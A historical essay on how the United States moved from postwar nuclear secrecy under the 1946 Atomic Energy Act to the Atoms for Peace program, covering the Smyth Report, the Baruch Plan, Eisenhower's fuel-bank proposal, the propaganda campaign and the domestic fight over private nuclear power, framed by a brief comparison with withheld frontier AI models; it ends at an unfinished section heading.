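# Atoms for Peace: how the United States moved from nuclear secrecy to nuclear exports, and what that suggests for withheld AI

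## The American nuclear monopoly and its secrecy law, 1942–1953

Under the Atoms for Peace program, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries from the mid-1950s. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the program in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. American agencies then trained foreign scientists, declassified large amounts of research, helped pay for reactors abroad and supplied their fuel. For most of the decade before the speech, American law had allowed almost none of this. The program laid the groundwork for today's system of international nuclear inspection. It also trained scientists in countries that later built bombs, the best known being India, which held its first nuclear test in 1974.

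People have recently begun comparing this history with AI. Like nuclear technology, frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have civilian and military uses, and their developers sometimes keep finished models from the public. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, quotes the laboratory's historian Nic Lewis asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" How useful the comparison is depends partly on what the United States withheld after 1945 and how well that worked.

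### Fission, fuel and reactors

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split in two, a process called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps the chain reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it multiply for about a millionth of a second.

More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which rarely splits in a reactor. Uranium-235, a slightly lighter form of uranium, splits easily but makes up only about 0.7 percent. Enrichment plants raise that share. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 percent uranium-235 and fuels most nuclear power stations. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 percent or more, and bomb designers usually want about 90 percent.

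A bomb can also be made from plutonium. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron without splitting, it turns within days into plutonium, which fissions about as readily as uranium-235. Reprocessing chemically separates this plutonium, and the leftover uranium, from used reactor fuel. Chemical separation works because plutonium and uranium are different elements, whereas an enrichment plant has to sort uranium isotopes, which are chemically almost identical, by a tiny difference in mass.

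Neutrons leave a fission too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a light material that slows them down. Ordinary water works, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel has to be enriched. Graphite and heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, absorb far fewer. A reactor that uses either one can run on natural uranium, so a country can build such a reactor without having an enrichment plant.

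A research reactor supplies neutrons for science, for training and for making the radioactive isotopes hospitals use, and its heat goes to waste. A power reactor uses the heat to raise steam and generate electricity. The physics is the same in both, and both make plutonium if their fuel contains uranium-238. The amount depends on the reactor's size and fuel.

Much of the science behind the bomb was public knowledge before the American project began. Henry DeWolf Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), recalled that by 1940 physicists everywhere knew about fission and the possible chain reaction. They also understood the principles of every separation method the project later used, and they expected plutonium to exist and to split like uranium-235. Nobody knew whether this knowledge could yield a bomb of practical military value.

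### Wartime secrecy and the wartime partners

President Franklin Roosevelt imposed what the history blog Restricted Data (2017) calls "absolute secrecy" on the US Army's Manhattan Project, which began in 1942. Harry Truman knew nothing about the project until he succeeded Roosevelt in 1945, as Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) recounts. Officials hid even the existence of plutonium, which any well-equipped laboratory could have discovered.

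The United States shared some of its nuclear secrets with Britain and Canada. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, pooled their countries' work under the code name Tube Alloys. Canada joined them on the committee that ran the exchange. Scientists in the same line of research were to share everything, but exchanges about building and running large plants needed case-by-case approval. Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the American president thought fair. The *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944), a State Department record of their talk at Hyde Park, contains their promise of full military and commercial collaboration after the defeat of Japan, unless both sides agreed to end it. They also rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project and seek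 international control.

### What the Smyth Report disclosed

Some of the project's leaders doubted that total secrecy could last beyond the first bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior science administrators, wrote to the Secretary of War in September 1944 that the public would need a detailed history after the first bomb, with "all the essential scientific facts", according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*. Smyth, a Princeton physicist who consulted for the project, had agreed in March 1944 to write the history. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

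Bush and Conant wanted the Smyth Report published because they thought voters could not judge atomic policy without facts. The security officers also favored publication, because so many people knew parts of the story that some of it would come out anyway, and they thought an official account would set a clear limit on what people could disclose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, set that limit in his foreword, warning that anyone who disclosed more could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act.

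Smyth (1945), *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, has chapters on plutonium production, on separating uranium isotopes by gaseous diffusion and by electromagnets, and on the bomb itself, but censors had cut material from it. Wellerstein (2012), *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, traces the cuts through letters between Smyth and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The censors kept basic nuclear physics but removed the metallurgy of plutonium, much of the chemistry, and all the work on implosion, the technique of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. Smyth later named two more omissions: the nature of the barriers in the gaseous-diffusion plant, and the effect of xenon, a fission product that absorbs so many neutrons that it nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

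Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, argues that the Smyth Report misled readers into thinking that physicists had built the bomb almost alone, when the hard part was the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, wrote to the magazine in reply that everything in the report was accurate and that its purpose was to show where the limits of secrecy were. Von Hippel has the stronger argument, because Smyth warned in his preface that secrecy had affected both the content and the emphasis. But Graham is right about the report's effect. Princeton University Press's first printing of 60,000 copies sold out on the day it appeared, and few buyers can have known how much was missing.

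### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress spent the next year debating whether soldiers or civilians should control the technology in peacetime. According to *Distillations*, even the supporters of civilian control agreed that security required secrecy. On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which moved the bomb project from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

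The law controlled atomic energy first through government ownership. All plutonium and enriched uranium under American jurisdiction became AEC property, regardless of who made it. Hospitals and universities could hold some with permission but could not own it. The AEC also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Any use of atomic energy outside research and medicine required a license, which the AEC could not issue until ninety days after it had reported to Congress on that kind of use. A private company therefore could not build a nuclear power station on its own initiative.

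The second instrument was a new category of secret called "restricted data". Congress defined it as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, and on using that material to produce power, except what the AEC decided it could safely publish. Ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but a new calculation about a reactor was secret from the moment someone wrote it down, so people call such data "born classified". Because the definition included power, the design of a civilian power station fell under the same rule as the design of a bomb.

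Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a court could impose death or life imprisonment for disclosing restricted data only if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States. Writers on the period often leave out these conditions when they say that disclosure carried the death penalty. Someone who passed restricted data to a friendly country to help it, without meaning to hurt the United States, still faced up to twenty years in prison.

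The Act also barred the exchange of information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive use existed. The AEC could not supply fissionable material to a foreign government or license one to use atomic energy, and no American could make such material abroad, even indirectly. Yet the Act's stated purposes included reciprocal sharing of industrial information once such safeguards were possible. On paper, the secrecy was temporary, and its end depended on negotiations then under way at the United Nations.

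### The failed plan for international control

The American proposal at those talks began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Their report of March 1946, much of it Oppenheimer's thinking, called for an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or run the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. National programs would keep only the safe uses. The committee and the board distrusted any scheme that left such plants in national hands and relied on inspections. *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis (Ozga 2001), points out that governments later settled on roughly that scheme, although analysts in the 1940s had emphatically rejected it as too weak.

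Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and he unveiled the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed its order by proposing a treaty banning nuclear weapons before any talks about verification, and he rejected giving up the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side changed its position in the following six months, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan was dead.

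Oppenheimer blamed Moscow for much of this, but not all. He thought American officials had offered a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement, and that they preached openness while guarding their own secrets. Congress was waiting for safeguards that were never established, so it never passed the resolution that would have lifted the ban on industrial exchange.

### Britain after the partnership

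The ban affected Britain most, though the two countries had begun to quarrel before it. In November 1945 Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's prime minister had signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Attlee took this to include help with the plutonium reactors his government planned to build. Truman replied in 1946 that he had meant only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack in any future war.

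This account comes from Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which also shows what leverage Britain still had. The two countries bought uranium ore jointly and from July 1946 split new supplies equally. Britain had no plants to use its half, so ore piled up there while the American program ran short. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada reached a *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement. The United States got most of the ore, and in return the partners agreed to exchange information in nine areas, so far as their laws allowed. Arneson conceded that the Americans shared less than the British wanted and attributed this to the 1946 Act.

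British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. The best-remembered argument for it came from Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, whom the British government's history blog quotes in *What's the Context?* (2022) as saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Britain exploded its first bomb off northwestern Australia on 3 October 1952. American secrecy does not fully explain the British program. According to Brown, in a chapter from Harvard's Belfer Center, British officials had begun contingency planning for plutonium in September 1945, almost a year before the Act. But the Act closed off a shared program on which Britain might have relied instead, and it left the United States with little say in the program Britain built.

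### Reactors abroad and the Soviet bomb

Other countries were building reactors too. Canada started a heavy-water reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, in September 1945, the first reactor of any kind outside the United States, and a much larger one there in 1947. Britain's first, a graphite reactor, followed in 1947. France had a small heavy-water reactor running by the end of 1948, and Norway, working with the Netherlands, had one by 1951. All of them ran on natural uranium, so the AEC's control of enriched uranium, the strongest part of the American monopoly, did not stop them. In a history of its foreign assistance, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists emerging commercial competition from Canada and Britain among the reasons Eisenhower gave up military secrecy over atomic energy.

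The larger failure concerned the Soviet Union. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts circulated the same dates again on 24 August 1949, according to a CIA history, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. American aircraft detected radioactivity from the test, and Truman (1949) told the public on 23 September in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R.*

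Secrecy probably gained the United States little time, and the law of 1946 came too late to stop the worst leak. As von Hippel notes, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, spies inside the wartime project when secrecy was tightest, had given Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Soviet designers tested that design before any of their own. Smyth thought in 1962 that complete silence might have delayed other countries by a few months, or a year or two at most. He considered Hiroshima the great disclosure because it proved that a bomb would work, and he thought any large industrial country with good engineers could make one after that. He was defending his own report, so his estimate deserves some caution. But he fairly pointed to the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union developed very quickly even though the United States released no official information about it.

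Withholding still had some use. A diffusion barrier is hard to design from first principles, and a state that has to do it alone spends money and years. Control of enriched uranium also kept it out of foreign hands while few others could make it. The monopoly on knowledge was weaker, but much of the law Congress had passed was built around controlling knowledge.

### Early 1953

In October 1951, Congress loosened the law slightly with *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the AEC share restricted data on uranium processing, reactors and the production of fissionable material with another nation, but never data on weapon design. All the commissioners had to agree to an exchange, and the President, with written advice from the National Security Council, had to find in writing that it would substantially promote American security. A congressional committee also had to receive thirty days' notice.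 These terms allowed a limited deal with a close ally but did not help a country that wanted to buy a reactor.

By the early 1950s, new weapons had made the assumptions of 1946 out of date. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device, which draws part of its energy from the fusion of hydrogen. It was about 500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower, newly elected, learned of the test from an AEC official who came armed and had orders to burn his briefing paper afterward. In January 1953 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer reported that the chief danger was no longer the existence of atomic bombs but the size of the stockpiles. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), the panel estimated that the Soviet Union might need as few as 600 bombs or as many as 15,000 to wreck the American economy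 beyond recovery, and that it could have 600 within a few years. The panel wanted the government to tell the public much more about these dangers.

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, three countries had tested nuclear weapons and several others had working reactors. The AEC still could not legally send any enriched uranium to an allied government or license an American company to build a reactor for an ally.

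## Diplomatic and propaganda reasons for sharing nuclear technology

The official push for openness in 1953 initially concerned nuclear weapons rather than reactors. Oppenheimer's State Department panel wanted Americans to understand the arms race, and by the end of the year its advice had led Eisenhower to offer uranium to other countries.

### The Oppenheimer panel and Operation Candor

Acheson, by then Secretary of State, had appointed the panel in April 1952. Its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, who soon became head of the CIA. *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, by the blogger johnw, quotes their main advice, that the government should "adopt a policy of candor toward the American people". They asked for at least as much candor toward Congress and responsible officials. They wanted the public to know, for instance, that the Soviet Union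 might have a thousand bombs within a few years and five thousand a few years later. They did not want to publish bomb designs.

The panel worried most about miscalculation. According to NuclearPolicy101, its members feared that one side might start a war to stop the other from getting enough bombs for a knockout blow, and find out too late that the other already had them. They also thought that any limit on nuclear material would have to work without intrusive inspections, which the Soviet Union would probably reject, as it had rejected the Baruch Plan.

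Oppenheimer briefed Eisenhower's staff and then argued the case in public. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), he wrote that the American rule for the atom had been "Let us keep ahead", and that this was no longer nearly enough. By then the administration had accepted candor, at least in principle. In May 1953, Eisenhower and his National Security Council approved Operation Candor, a plan to tell the public about the arms race (johnw, *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*).

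C.D. Jackson, a former publisher of *Fortune* who advised the President on psychological warfare, took charge of the drafting. NuclearPolicy101 counts "The Chance for Peace", a speech Eisenhower gave on 16 April, as the first in the series, although it came before the formal approval. In it he suggested international control of atomic energy but gave few details. Jackson's team then wrote several drafts about the nuclear danger, but Jackson and others found them too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them. A speech warning people that they might not survive a surprise attack also needed to offer them something, and nobody had yet worked out what to offer.

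The matter became more urgent in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 0.4 megatons, roughly twenty times as powerful as its first and a step toward a true hydrogen bomb.

### How the fuel bank would have worked

In late summer Eisenhower thought of an offer in which the United States and the Soviet Union would each give natural uranium and fissile material (enriched uranium and plutonium) to a new international agency. The agency would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Officials came to call the idea the "A-Bank", and later writers have called it a fuel bank.

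Equal contributions would have favored the United States, because it had far more material and more plants to produce it. If, hypothetically, the Americans had enough for 1,000 bombs and the Soviets enough for 200, and each gave up enough for 100, the American stock would shrink by a tenth and the Soviet stock by half. The American lead would grow from 5:1 to 9:1. Eisenhower's planners saw this and, according to Krige in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, suggested a contribution of "X", which the American stockpile could bear but which would be "difficult for the Soviets to match".

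The planners cared even more about the absolute size of the Soviet stock. If the Soviet Union needed several hundred bombs to destroy the American economy, every kilogram it gave away would delay it in building that many. The bank also met the Oppenheimer panel's condition on inspections, because each side could see what the other delivered without sending anyone into its plants. Eisenhower and his staff called the scheme "Baruch by the backdoor". If Moscow refused, it would be denying cheap energy to poor countries and would suffer politically for it. The United States therefore stood to gain something whatever the Soviet Union did.

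The plan also had weaknesses. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, had to find a way to stop people from turning the international agency's material into bombs. He proposed diluting it in liquid, so that a thief would need a supertanker full of the solution to make a single weapon. Eisenhower went ahead even though the plan put no limit on new production of fissile material and Strauss had warned him that hydrogen bombs would undercut it. A hydrogen bomb needs only a fraction of the fissile material that a pure fission bomb of the same power needs, so once the Soviet Union had mastered it, a smaller stock would be enough for a knockout blow.

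Eisenhower presented the proposal to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, straight from a meeting in Bermuda where the Americans had told Churchill about it. Part of the speech came from Operation Candor. He told the delegates that the American arsenal exceeded many times over all the explosives of the Second World War, and that a larger arsenal would not prevent terrible damage in a surprise attack. He did not say how many bombs the United States or the Soviet Union had. He then asked the governments "principally involved" to begin contributing to an International Atomic Energy Agency under the United Nations, and left the ratio between their contributions to private talks. The delegates applauded so warmly that, in Krige's account, he was almost in tears.

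### What became of the bank

American and Soviet officials began those talks in March 1954, and the Soviet side raised an objection the Americans could not answer. Power reactors make plutonium, so an agency that spread them around the world would also spread the means to make bombs. Strauss's dilution scheme covered the material that went into the agency, but neither he nor Eisenhower had considered the plutonium the reactors would produce. NuclearPolicy101 says the Russians "had a point".

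Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, suggested that the agency run its own multinational fuel plants, so that developing countries would have no reason to enrich uranium or separate plutonium themselves. But the agency did not exist yet, and only four countries knew how to do this work.

The Soviet Union meanwhile accused the United States of watering down its own offer. The *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) by the Operations Coordinating Board, an interagency body that followed up the National Security Council's decisions, describes the government's reply. By 1 December, information officers were already rebutting the charge by citing the announcement that the United States would set aside 100 kilograms of nuclear material for the agency. Even if all of it had been weapons-grade uranium, it would have made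 only a few bombs.

The American pledge later rose to 40,000 kilograms, but Krige notes that this did nothing to slow the growth of the American arsenal. The Soviet Union never gave up enough material to slow the growth of its own. The agency opened in 1957 and became known mainly for inspections and technical help, while most countries got their reactors and fuel directly from a supplier government. The bank therefore failed to limit Soviet bombs, but the promise to help other countries use atomic energy survived.

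### Rearmament and the New Look

On 30 October 1953, less than six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower's administration approved NSC 162/2, its basic security policy. The paper's opening, reprinted on the website Alpha History, gives the aim as meeting the Soviet threat while avoiding "seriously weakening the US economy". The policy, which became known as the New Look, was to rely less on soldiers and more on nuclear weapons, which the United States would treat like any other munitions if attacked. As a result, according to Krige, the American stockpile grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960, while military spending fell from about 70 percent of the federal budget to about 50 percent.

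Krige concludes that Atoms for Peace was meant to draw attention away from this buildup and to strengthen American military supremacy. The planners' remark about a contribution the Soviets could not match supports this conclusion, as does Jackson's part in the project. Jackson called Atoms for Peace a "direct challenge to the Soviets' near monopoly of 'peace' propaganda". The Soviets had courted foreign opinion for years with peace congresses and appeals against the bomb, and Jackson wanted a reply that would have an effect on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

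Some of the evidence on the other side comes from minutes that Eisenhower had no reason to shape for the public. The National Security Council (1955) minutes for 10 February show him telling his advisers that he would accept the abolition of all nuclear weapons "right this minute" if someone could show him a foolproof system, even without cuts in conventional forces. He had become convinced that no such system was possible and had returned to the official position, which tied nuclear cuts to conventional ones. He also followed up the bank proposal in 1956 by proposing that both countries stop producing fissile material for weapons, a ban that the new agency might one day verify. According to NuclearPolicy101, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Congress that year that the main attraction of both proposals was to keep the Soviet Union from building a stockpile large enough for a completely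 devastating attack.

Eisenhower probably did intend the proposed bank of nuclear material as arms control, but it required little sacrifice from the United States. He wanted to limit Soviet bombs and had no plan to limit American ones, so the Soviet Union had little reason to accept. Krige is right that the speech made the American nuclear buildup easier to defend, but the administration had already chosen the buildup for reasons of cost and strategy and would have gone ahead without the speech.

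### Castle Bravo and the information campaign

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, more than a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb and far more than its designers expected. Winds carried the fallout over a much wider area than they had planned for, and the military had to evacuate islanders, some of whom could not go home for years. Radioactive ash fell for nearly three hours on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat about 80 nautical miles from the explosion. Most of its 23 crew members fell ill, and one died in September. People protested in Japan and well beyond.

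Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech at the UN almost three months before the Bravo test. Krige presents Atoms for Peace as a response to the test, but he misdates the test to 1953. Bravo helps explain why the government publicized peaceful uses of atomic energy so heavily afterward. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to the National Security Council that Bravo was leading the world to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Dulles told him that European allies also thought the United States too militaristic.

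The campaign was already large by then. According to the Operations Coordinating Board, the Voice of America gave the subject more consistent attention than any other, partly to counter protests against American bomb tests. The press service of the U.S. Information Agency (USIA), which ran publicity abroad, made Atoms for Peace its top priority and sent out 91 news items between July and mid-October 1954. The agency was making three films, and it showed audiences in 34 countries newsreel footage of peaceful nuclear uses without naming itself as the source. Publishers were preparing fifteen foreign-language editions of a book by Gordon Dean, a former AEC chairman.

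Traveling exhibitions were the most visible part of the campaign. One opened in Rome in June 1954 and then toured 18 Italian cities. Another opened in São Paulo in August, and a third opened at the Berlin Fair in September before touring Germany. USIA was preparing others for Belgium, for India and East Pakistan, and for the Middle East, and it planned to send a set of 27 large color panels to each of its information centers.

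The board had only weak evidence that any of this changed minds. It cited supportive resolutions from two international women's organizations and a British cooperative society, and the London *Economist*'s description of the proposal as "genuine psychological warfare". It admitted that influential people in industrial countries were waiting to see real machines. In poorer countries, people tended to see atomic energy as a cure for basic economic ills, and opinion leaders wanted complete power stations more than the training needed to run them.

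The clearest evidence for the propaganda reading is a confidential draft dated 25 January, the Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955). The staff wanted more publicity for peaceful uses "in order to reduce attention to nuclear weapons" news. They recommended releasing stories about peaceful uses just before and just after weapons tests that would fill the papers, starting with the first shot of the new series in Nevada. They attached a calendar for 1955 with columns for international politics, weapons events and peaceful events. In the first quarter, it lists stories from the Nevada test site in one column and the opening ceremonies of a reactor school near Chicago in another. The draft shows only what the staff recommended, and some calendar entries were tentative, but it is strong evidence that some officials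 wanted to use news about reactors to crowd out news about bombs.

The board expected the coming tests to cause trouble abroad, "especially in the Far East", and its plans often mention Japan. The AEC had recently given the Japanese government a technical library of about 10,000 research reports, and the calendar tentatively schedules exhibitions in Japan, Burma and Thailand for the spring. It also lists a proposed international rally against atomic and hydrogen weapons in Hiroshima on 6 August. A UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy was to open in Geneva two days later. Nothing in the draft suggests that anyone chose the Geneva date to compete with the rally, but the planners' job was to time the news, so they very likely noticed how close the dates were.

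The staff also advised against announcing radiation hazards at awkward moments, such as meetings of the NATO Council or the opening of the UN General Assembly. On 10 February 1955, Strauss told the National Security Council that he had removed references to genetic effects from the AEC's public statement on fallout because scientists knew so little about them. He said he had also dropped a map because its legend would be too hard to read. Dulles thought the shorter version "more reassuring in tone". Two years earlier, the Oppenheimer panel had asked for candor about the kind of weapon that produced this fallout.

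### The National Security Council debate of February 1955

The campaign created expectations that the United States could not yet meet. In December the Operations Coordinating Board had warned that people abroad expected nuclear electricity sooner than the technology or its cost allowed, and that they might accuse the United States of deliberately withholding a benefit to mankind if it did not arrive. The council took up the problem at the same February meeting, while discussing NSC 5507, a draft policy on atomic power abroad.

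Much of the argument concerned a proposal to build an experimental power reactor in the United States with foreign scientists. Strauss called the idea a "Tower of Babel" and objected that foreigners would see very advanced American designs. Admiral Arthur Radford, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that inviting only a few countries would offend the rest, while inviting many would endanger American secrets. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, went further and wanted to drop plans to build nuclear power plants abroad for the time being.

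Dulles said he could not argue with the technical objections, but that abandoning Atoms for Peace would be "altogether disastrous" for foreign policy. The government had spent more than a year offering the world a great benefit, and he warned of serious trouble for the country if the offer proved to be "a dud and a bluff". He also dreaded what would happen if the Soviets got ahead. He added that if the speeches had promised more than the AEC had achieved, this might usefully push it to work faster.

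Dulles also noticed that the draft policy promised only "continuing study" of building large power reactors abroad. He asked Strauss whether the United States would build reactors in countries such as Belgium. Strauss said those countries would build their own, with their own money and American advice. George Humphrey, the Secretary of the Treasury, agreed with Dulles that the passage misled readers about American intentions and should be deleted.

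Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said that Eisenhower's speech had transformed "the entire atmosphere and attitude" toward the United States there, and that a USIA exhibition at the UN had a similarly electrifying effect. He wanted the country to win over young leaders worldwide, and he thought it would be a terrible mistake to let the Soviet Union even catch up in peaceful atomic energy. Lodge had good reason to value approval at the UN, since winning it was part of his job. The exhibition may have impressed delegates without making them any more willing to support American policy.

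Robert Cutler, the President's national security assistant, made the strongest objection, calling it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries without the technical skills to use it. Eisenhower replied that a country could train its staff while the reactor was being built. He disliked the joint experiment, which he called a "gimmick", so Strauss and the Joint Chiefs won that point. But he overrode the doubters on the larger question. He wanted the council to stress the positive side of the program and "push ahead vigorously", and when Humphrey urged caution, he answered that the state of the world made the risk worth taking. He also wanted to move quickly on negotiations with Turkey, an ally short of electricity.

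The council's formal decision was only to defer NSC 5507 for revision and ask Strauss for a full report in March. But the President had settled the direction of the policy before he had the figures, largely on diplomatic grounds. He ended by praising Britain for its scientific cooperation since the war and calling the American response to it "foolish and stupid".

Nobody in the recorded discussion asked whether a country that received a reactor might use it to make plutonium for weapons. Soviet negotiators had raised this possibility eleven months earlier. When Radford and Wilson spoke of security, they meant the danger of foreigners learning American secrets. A good explanation, from NuclearPolicy101, is that the administration worried mainly about a Soviet knockout blow and much less about new countries getting a few bombs. Officials also expected economical nuclear power to be a decade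 or more away, so the problem did not seem urgent. But the research reactors that Strauss listed that day as already under way would be ready much sooner.

### How real the Soviet competition was

Dulles and Lodge had some reason to worry about the Soviet Union. In June 1954 it connected a small reactor at Obninsk, near Moscow, to the electricity grid. In January 1955 it offered nuclear help to China and several Eastern European allies. The Operations Coordinating Board listed an exhibition on atomic power that a Hungarian-Soviet society was planning in Budapest for February. At the Geneva conference that August, Soviet scientists discussed their reactor program with Western colleagues. Krige describes this as the first fairly open exchange on such matters between Soviet and American researchers since the war.

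The early Soviet offers went to communist countries that would not have received American reactors anyway, so the United States lost no customers. The Soviet Union also never overtook the United States as a supplier. It eventually exported more than 11 tons of highly enriched uranium, mostly for research reactors, while the United States exported more than 25 tons. So in early 1955, Dulles was reacting mostly to what Moscow might do next.

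Egypt shows that he was partly right. In late 1954 the United States was helping Egypt train specialists and set up a radioisotope laboratory in Cairo. But Egypt's first research reactor, which started up in 1961, came from the Soviet Union. By then, a country that both sides were courting could get a reactor even if the United States refused to supply one.

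## Commercial pressure at home and competition from abroad

American manufacturers and electric utilities also wanted the government to open its nuclear monopoly, mostly so they could do business at home. In the fall of 1952, a year before Eisenhower's speech, the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, reported broad interest in nuclear power. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), the committee concluded that developing it would require administrative and financial arrangements that the 1946 Act did not allow.

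### What state ownership prevented

Companies already worked on reactors, but only under contract to the AEC. Westinghouse, for example, was developing one for an aircraft carrier at a government laboratory in Pennsylvania, but could not own the finished reactor. Somebody once called the government monopoly an "island of socialism", according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*.

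Herbert Marks, a former general counsel of the AEC, writes in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development* that companies wanted to own nuclear power stations, own or lease the fuel, and patent their inventions, instead of working as "hired hands of the Government". They accepted that safety and security required some regulation, and they did not object to licenses.

The administration agreed with much of this. On 31 March 1953 the National Security Council adopted a policy that made competitive nuclear power a national goal. The owners of power stations would carry the financial risk, while the government went on paying for long-term research. Eisenhower thought private companies would speed up the work but doubted they would take part without large subsidies. In 1954 the AEC's commissioners asked Congress to let more private companies into the field. According to TIME, they warned that continued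 government dominance could change American society as much as nuclear power itself.

Duquesne Light of Pittsburgh was the first utility to come forward. After the administration canceled the carrier reactor to save money, the AEC decided to turn it into a power station, and Duquesne offered a site at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The company would supply the turbines, run the plant, pay part of the cost of the reactor and buy the electricity at a price favorable to the government. The offer was better than the AEC had expected. Because the government would own the reactor and pay for most of it, Duquesne was getting an early place in the industry at fairly modest risk.

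### The dispute over private power

The bill to replace the 1946 Act revived an older dispute about who should supply the country's electricity. In 1954, according to Marks, private utilities had about 65 percent of generating capacity. Public bodies and customer-owned cooperatives had nearly 20 percent, up from 4 or 5 percent in 1932, and factories, mines and railroads had the rest, which they used to supply themselves. Much of the public growth came from federal dams. The law gave public systems and cooperatives first claim on the dams' cheap electricity, and many towns set up their own systems to use it. Some private companies had to sell out to them.

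Supporters of public power wanted to treat atomic power like hydroelectric power from federal dams. They argued that taxpayers had paid for the whole atomic enterprise and that the government owned the fuel just as it owned the falling water at a dam. Some also saw public power stations as a yardstick for judging whether private monopolies charged fair rates. At first, supporters of public power called any weakening of the federal atomic monopoly premature. Democrats in Congress added that the United States could keep its lead only through a strong government reactor program, and that the bill would "give away" technology the public had paid for.

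Republicans and industry wanted private companies to own reactors under license, with the government keeping title to the fuel. Their precedent was coal, oil and gas, which private companies had always developed. Marks thought the comparison with dams was plausible, but noted that the federal claim to water power rested largely on the government's authority over navigable rivers, which had no equivalent for other fuels.

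A plan for a coal-fired power station made the quarrel much worse. Under the proposed Dixon-Yates contract, the AEC would have bought electricity from private utilities that planned to build the station on the Mississippi River. This would have replaced power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the largest symbol of public power, and Democrats suspected the administration of using the AEC to undermine it. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico proposed an amendment to stop the purchase, which set off what TIME's *The Congress* called "one of the bitterest filibusters ever". The dispute delayed the whole bill, including provisions that would let the United States share reactor technology with other countries. Eisenhower signed it on 30 August 1954, allowing private companies to own reactors.

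Private companies were slow to pay for nuclear plants. When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) invited proposals for private demonstration plants, offering to lend the fuel and help with research and operating costs, it received four. None strictly followed its criteria, and two asked for government projects with industrial participation. Holl and colleagues describe the AEC's dilemma: giving more help would make the plants more like Shippingport, but giving less would leave it less able to direct the technology. The AEC eventually accepted all four proposals.

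That response supported the Democrats' argument that the industry needed public money, and in 1956 they tried to have the government build six more plants. Their bill passed the Senate but failed in the House, where private utilities opposed it, as did coal interests, who saw any atomic electricity as a threat, according to Senator Anderson's account in Atomic Insights' *Senator Clinton Anderson on fossil fuel opposition to atomic energy*.

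### Would reactors pay where coal was dear?

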